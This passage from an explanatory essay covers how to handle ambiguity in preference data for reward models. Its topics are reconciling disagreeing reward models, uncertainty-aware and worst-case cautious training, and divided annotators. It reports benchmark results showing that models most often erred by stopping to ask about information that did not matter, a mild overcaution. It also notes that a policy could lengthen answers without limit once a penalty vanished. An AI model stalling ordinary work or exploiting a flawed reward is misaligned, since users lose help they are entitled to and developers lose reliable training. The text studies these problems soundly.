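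Reconcile is awkward to use with reward models because it changes the predicted probability for a group of pairs, and the new probabilities may not correspond to any set of scores. If a policy needs one score per answer, the developer has to retrain the reward model on the new labels. Reconcile is then mainly useful for finding which model is wrong and where.

The labels in step 3 must be new ones that neither model trained on. The number the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how complex the models are, but it grows quickly as α shrinks. Measuring the average outcome in a single group that makes up a share α of cases takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(αε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, full reconciliation takes about 1/α² times as many, or 400 times as many when α is 5%.

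The conclusion also holds only when cases are as common as they are in the labelled data. Suppose a developer runs Reconcile on held-back pairs from the original dataset, in which accuracy and length always rise together. Both models predict 73% for every pair, so the algorithm finds no disagreement and stops in step 1, even though the models still disagree about the short accurate answer. Roth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the sample doesn't represent the population, the models may disagree about many people in that population.

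When the labelled data includes plenty of the pairs that two reward models disagree on, at least one model needs correcting, and the developer can use those labels to correct it. If the models still disagree after the developer has reconciled them, the disputed pairs must therefore be rare or missing in the data, and the developer has to collect more labels. If one random pair in a thousand is of the disputed kind, getting 50 relevant labels takes about 50,000 judgements on random pairs, but only 50 if the developer picks the pairs.

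For the few cases still in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest either putting more resources into each decision, for instance by sending it to a panel of experts, or giving the person concerned the benefit of the doubt. A developer could do the same with the remaining comparisons. But this is practical only while such cases are rare, and policy training can make a rare kind of answer common.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God randomly chose half of the days, before time began, and made rain certain on them. We can't tell the two worlds apart from any record of the weather. Similarly, two reconciled models that both predict 50% for a pair don't show whether its annotators are indifferent or divided.

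### Reconciliation in practice

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm 4,517 times on five datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and crime. Each run started with two models of similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least 5% of cases. The algorithm finished in one to seven rounds, while the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. In nearly all runs, the disagreement on separate test cases fell to zero, and the models usually became more accurate.

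When a developer reconciles more than two models, the order affects the result. On one dataset, the final squared error was 0.146 for one order and 0.155 for another. The procedure is robust to bad models, though. When Behzad and colleagues replaced models in a group with random guessers, two or three replacements were enough to ruin a majority vote, while sequential reconciliation kept working until every original model had been replaced. This is encouraging for an ensemble in which most members share an error and one doesn't, as long as there are labels to show which one is right. Such labels were available in all of these tests because the labelled cases and the test cases came from the same source.

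Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapt the idea to a set of 25 good models and combine it with two other methods:

- **Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the models that disagree most and corrects whichever does worse on the disputed labelled cases. It keeps a correction only if the error on those cases falls.
- **Local patching** looks at the labelled cases nearest to a new one. If a model's errors there mostly go in one direction, it shifts the model's prediction the other way.
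- **Outlier correction** changes labels that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts.

On four datasets, pairwise reconciliation reduced the share of cases on which two models differed noticeably by 91% to nearly 100%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. But the distance between the predictions and the outcomes of similar labelled cases fell by only 1% to 5%, because making models agree doesn't remove a bias they share. Local patching reduced that distance by 6% to 14%, but it lowered accuracy somewhat when used alone. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that they used too few neighbours.

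Two features of these methods would be risky with preference data. Pairwise reconciliation moves a corrected model partly towards the labels and partly towards the set's original average. Suppose the labels give the short accurate answer a 73% chance, but a shared error has put the average prediction at 30%. With equal weight on both, the corrected model predicts about 52%. Outlier correction is riskier, since the labels that contradict a confident ensemble are the ones that could expose its shared error. In the experiments, adding it also lowered the reduction in disagreement to between 57% and 67%.

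### Training cautiously

Labels aren't always available, because people may be unable to judge the answers reliably or a search may have found far more open comparisons than the budget covers. A developer can then train the policy to gain less from uncertain scores.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does this with the variance between ten identically configured reward models. The models are not fully independent, because the researchers trained one model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 comparisons, froze everything except its scoring layer, and trained ten such layers in parallel. Even so, the variance between the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4 on the benchmarks they checked, a standard deviation of about 2 points.

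The method multiplies each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of that answer's score across the models, so an answer on which they disagree needs a higher average score to become much more common.

The paper illustrates the effect with three possible answers. The worst answer's estimated score is so uncertain that it is sometimes the highest of the three by chance. The starting policy picks each answer a third of the time. Training that ignores the uncertainty has a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for training that accounts for it.

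The researchers then trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings. This table shows how many ended up worse than the reference policy:

| Policy | Source of the scores | Ordinary training | Cautious training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten scoring layers | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
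| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Average quality was statistically the same under both methods in every setting. Caution made both bad and very good outcomes rarer.

I would not rely much on the size of these effects. Only the first row uses trained reward models, with a larger reward model's scores treated as the truth. In the other six, a language model gave a range for how pleasing people would find a text, training used a random number from that range, and the researchers defined the truth as its midpoint, so the errors averaged zero by construction. The method's theory makes the same assumption, which rules out shared errors. The cautious penalty may also have helped partly because it was stronger. In the published algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the cautious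 one has a weight equal to the variance, so the cautious policies probably stayed closer to the reference policy on all answers. A comparison with an equally strong ordinary penalty would show how much of the benefit came from using the variance.

In the running example, when all models satisfy a + b = 1, their scores for an answer vary in proportion to the difference between its accuracy and its length. The variance is zero for answers in which both rise together, so training favours the one direction that the data supports. But if pretraining had given every model weights of (0, 1), the variance would be zero for every answer, so the penalty would disappear and the policy could make its answers longer without limit. A developer should therefore keep the ordinary penalty and add the variance term to it.

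### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

Another cautious approach considers every reward that fits the data, regardless of how many models agree on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss for each possible decision under each possible reward, then choose the decision whose largest loss over all compatible rewards is smallest. They call that minimized worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It measures how much harm the ambiguity in the data could do, whereas Skalse and colleagues asked only whether a task tolerates that ambiguity.

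In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a person called Alice likes driving past some objects more than others, and a learner wants to know how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The true difference is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback are compatible with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner who picked an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Even the safest estimate is poor, since the feedback doesn't show which way of driving Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli say that when the worst-case loss is too large, one has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

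Uninformativeness depends on the task. In the running example, it is zero for predicting the gap in a recorded pair. For predicting the gap between the short accurate answer and the long inaccurate one, it is infinite before the 50 new judgements and about 0.6 after them, setting aside the 5% chance that the interval does not contain the true value.

Their algorithm estimates such differences and doesn't train language models, but we can apply the principle to the policy in the running example. This table compares three policies at the same distance from the reference policy, 6.25 nats:

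| Policy | Change in (accuracy, length) | Gain if the intended weights are (2, −1) | Gain if they are (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on (2, −1) | (+3.2, −1.6) | 7.9 | −1.6 |
| Trained on (0, 1) | (0, +3.5) | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Best in the worst case | (+2.5, +2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last policy gains 2.5 points under every pair of weights that sums to 1, because it raises accuracy and length equally. Every other policy at this distance gains less under some of these weights. But if the intended weights are (2, −1), the developer gives up more than two-thirds of the possible gain, and the policy writes longer answers to people who want shorter ones. With more features and fewer comparisons, there might be no change that increases every compatible reward, and the reference policy would then have the best worst case.

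These gains are measured relative to the reference policy because otherwise the free constant C(x) would make the worst case equally bad for every policy. As with the unanimity rule, the guarantee holds only if the intended reward is among the compatible ones.

Caution therefore makes most sense when mistakes are serious and labels can't be obtained. If 50 labels would settle the question, collecting them is better than giving up two-thirds of the gain by being cautious.

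### When the annotators are divided

More labels can also show that there is no single answer. Suppose half of the annotators have weights of (1, 0) and half have weights of (0, 1). Both groups choose the longer, more accurate answer in 73% of recorded pairs. Between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, the first group chooses the accurate one 73% of the time and the second group 27%, which averages 50%. With 50 labels the developer learns that a − b is within about 0.55 of zero, and with 5,000 that it is within about 0.055. The fitted weights approach (0.5, 0.5), although no annotator has those weights. With β at 0.2, the policy would make its answers 2.5 standard deviations longer, although the first group wants no change in length and the second wants an increase of five standard deviations.

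If repeated questions show that the annotators are divided and not indifferent, somebody has to make a choice that the data can't make. At least three kinds of decision are possible:

- **Write a rule.** This suits questions where everyone has to live with the same answer, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. The developer can publish the rule and tell annotators to apply it, and new labels then measure how well they follow it.
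- **Offer a choice.** If the question mostly affects the person reading the answer, as length does, users can pick a setting or one of several policies.
- **Have the model ask.** This suits questions whose answer depends on the situation, provided that the reply would change what the model does.

A model that asks about every open preference would be tiresome to use, and often it doesn't need to ask. If one answer is both the most accurate and the longest, annotators who favor accuracy and those who favor length both rank it first. The model can give that answer without asking, even if the two groups disagree about the others.

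In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026), Li, Lin and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when missing information matters to a decision. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment and the prompt leaves out how one person ranks two of the options. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should act. If the best apartment depends on the missing ranking, the model should ask for it. Other tasks leave the group's objective open. Still others set requirements that nothing can satisfy, and the model should then propose the permitted change to them with the lowest penalty. The researchers wrote the tasks in matched pairs, so that each missing piece of information mattered in one version but not the other. They used an exact solver to determine the right response.

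GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, and did so in both versions of a pair 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 failures, 303 came from the half of the tasks where it should have acted, so it failed about 14% of those and under 1% of the rest. It rarely missed an open question that mattered, and most of its errors were stopping for one that didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

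The wording of the request changed the results. The researchers gave three models a smaller set of tasks in the original wording, then with an exact description of the required answer, and then with an added request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible ranking. This table shows how often the models got both versions of a pair right:

| Model | Original wording | Exact description | Description and evidence |
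|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

The evidence request is an instruction for the model to work out what it would do in each case before deciding whether to ask, and it is sensible for ordinary use too. A general reminder about when to intervene, added to the exact description, helped only a little. On 540 tasks that required asking or proposing a change first, GPT-6 Astra finished 99% correctly after it received a reply.

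In these tasks the prompt sets out the options and the known preferences, so the model can work out what is missing. Users rarely describe their wishes that completely, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a model can notice a gap in the preference data it was trained on. A policy that has learned to write long answers has no record that the comparisons didn't determine the preferred length. A developer who has found the gap can tell the model about it, for example by instructing it to ask how much detail the user wants whenever a short and a long answer would lead to different decisions.
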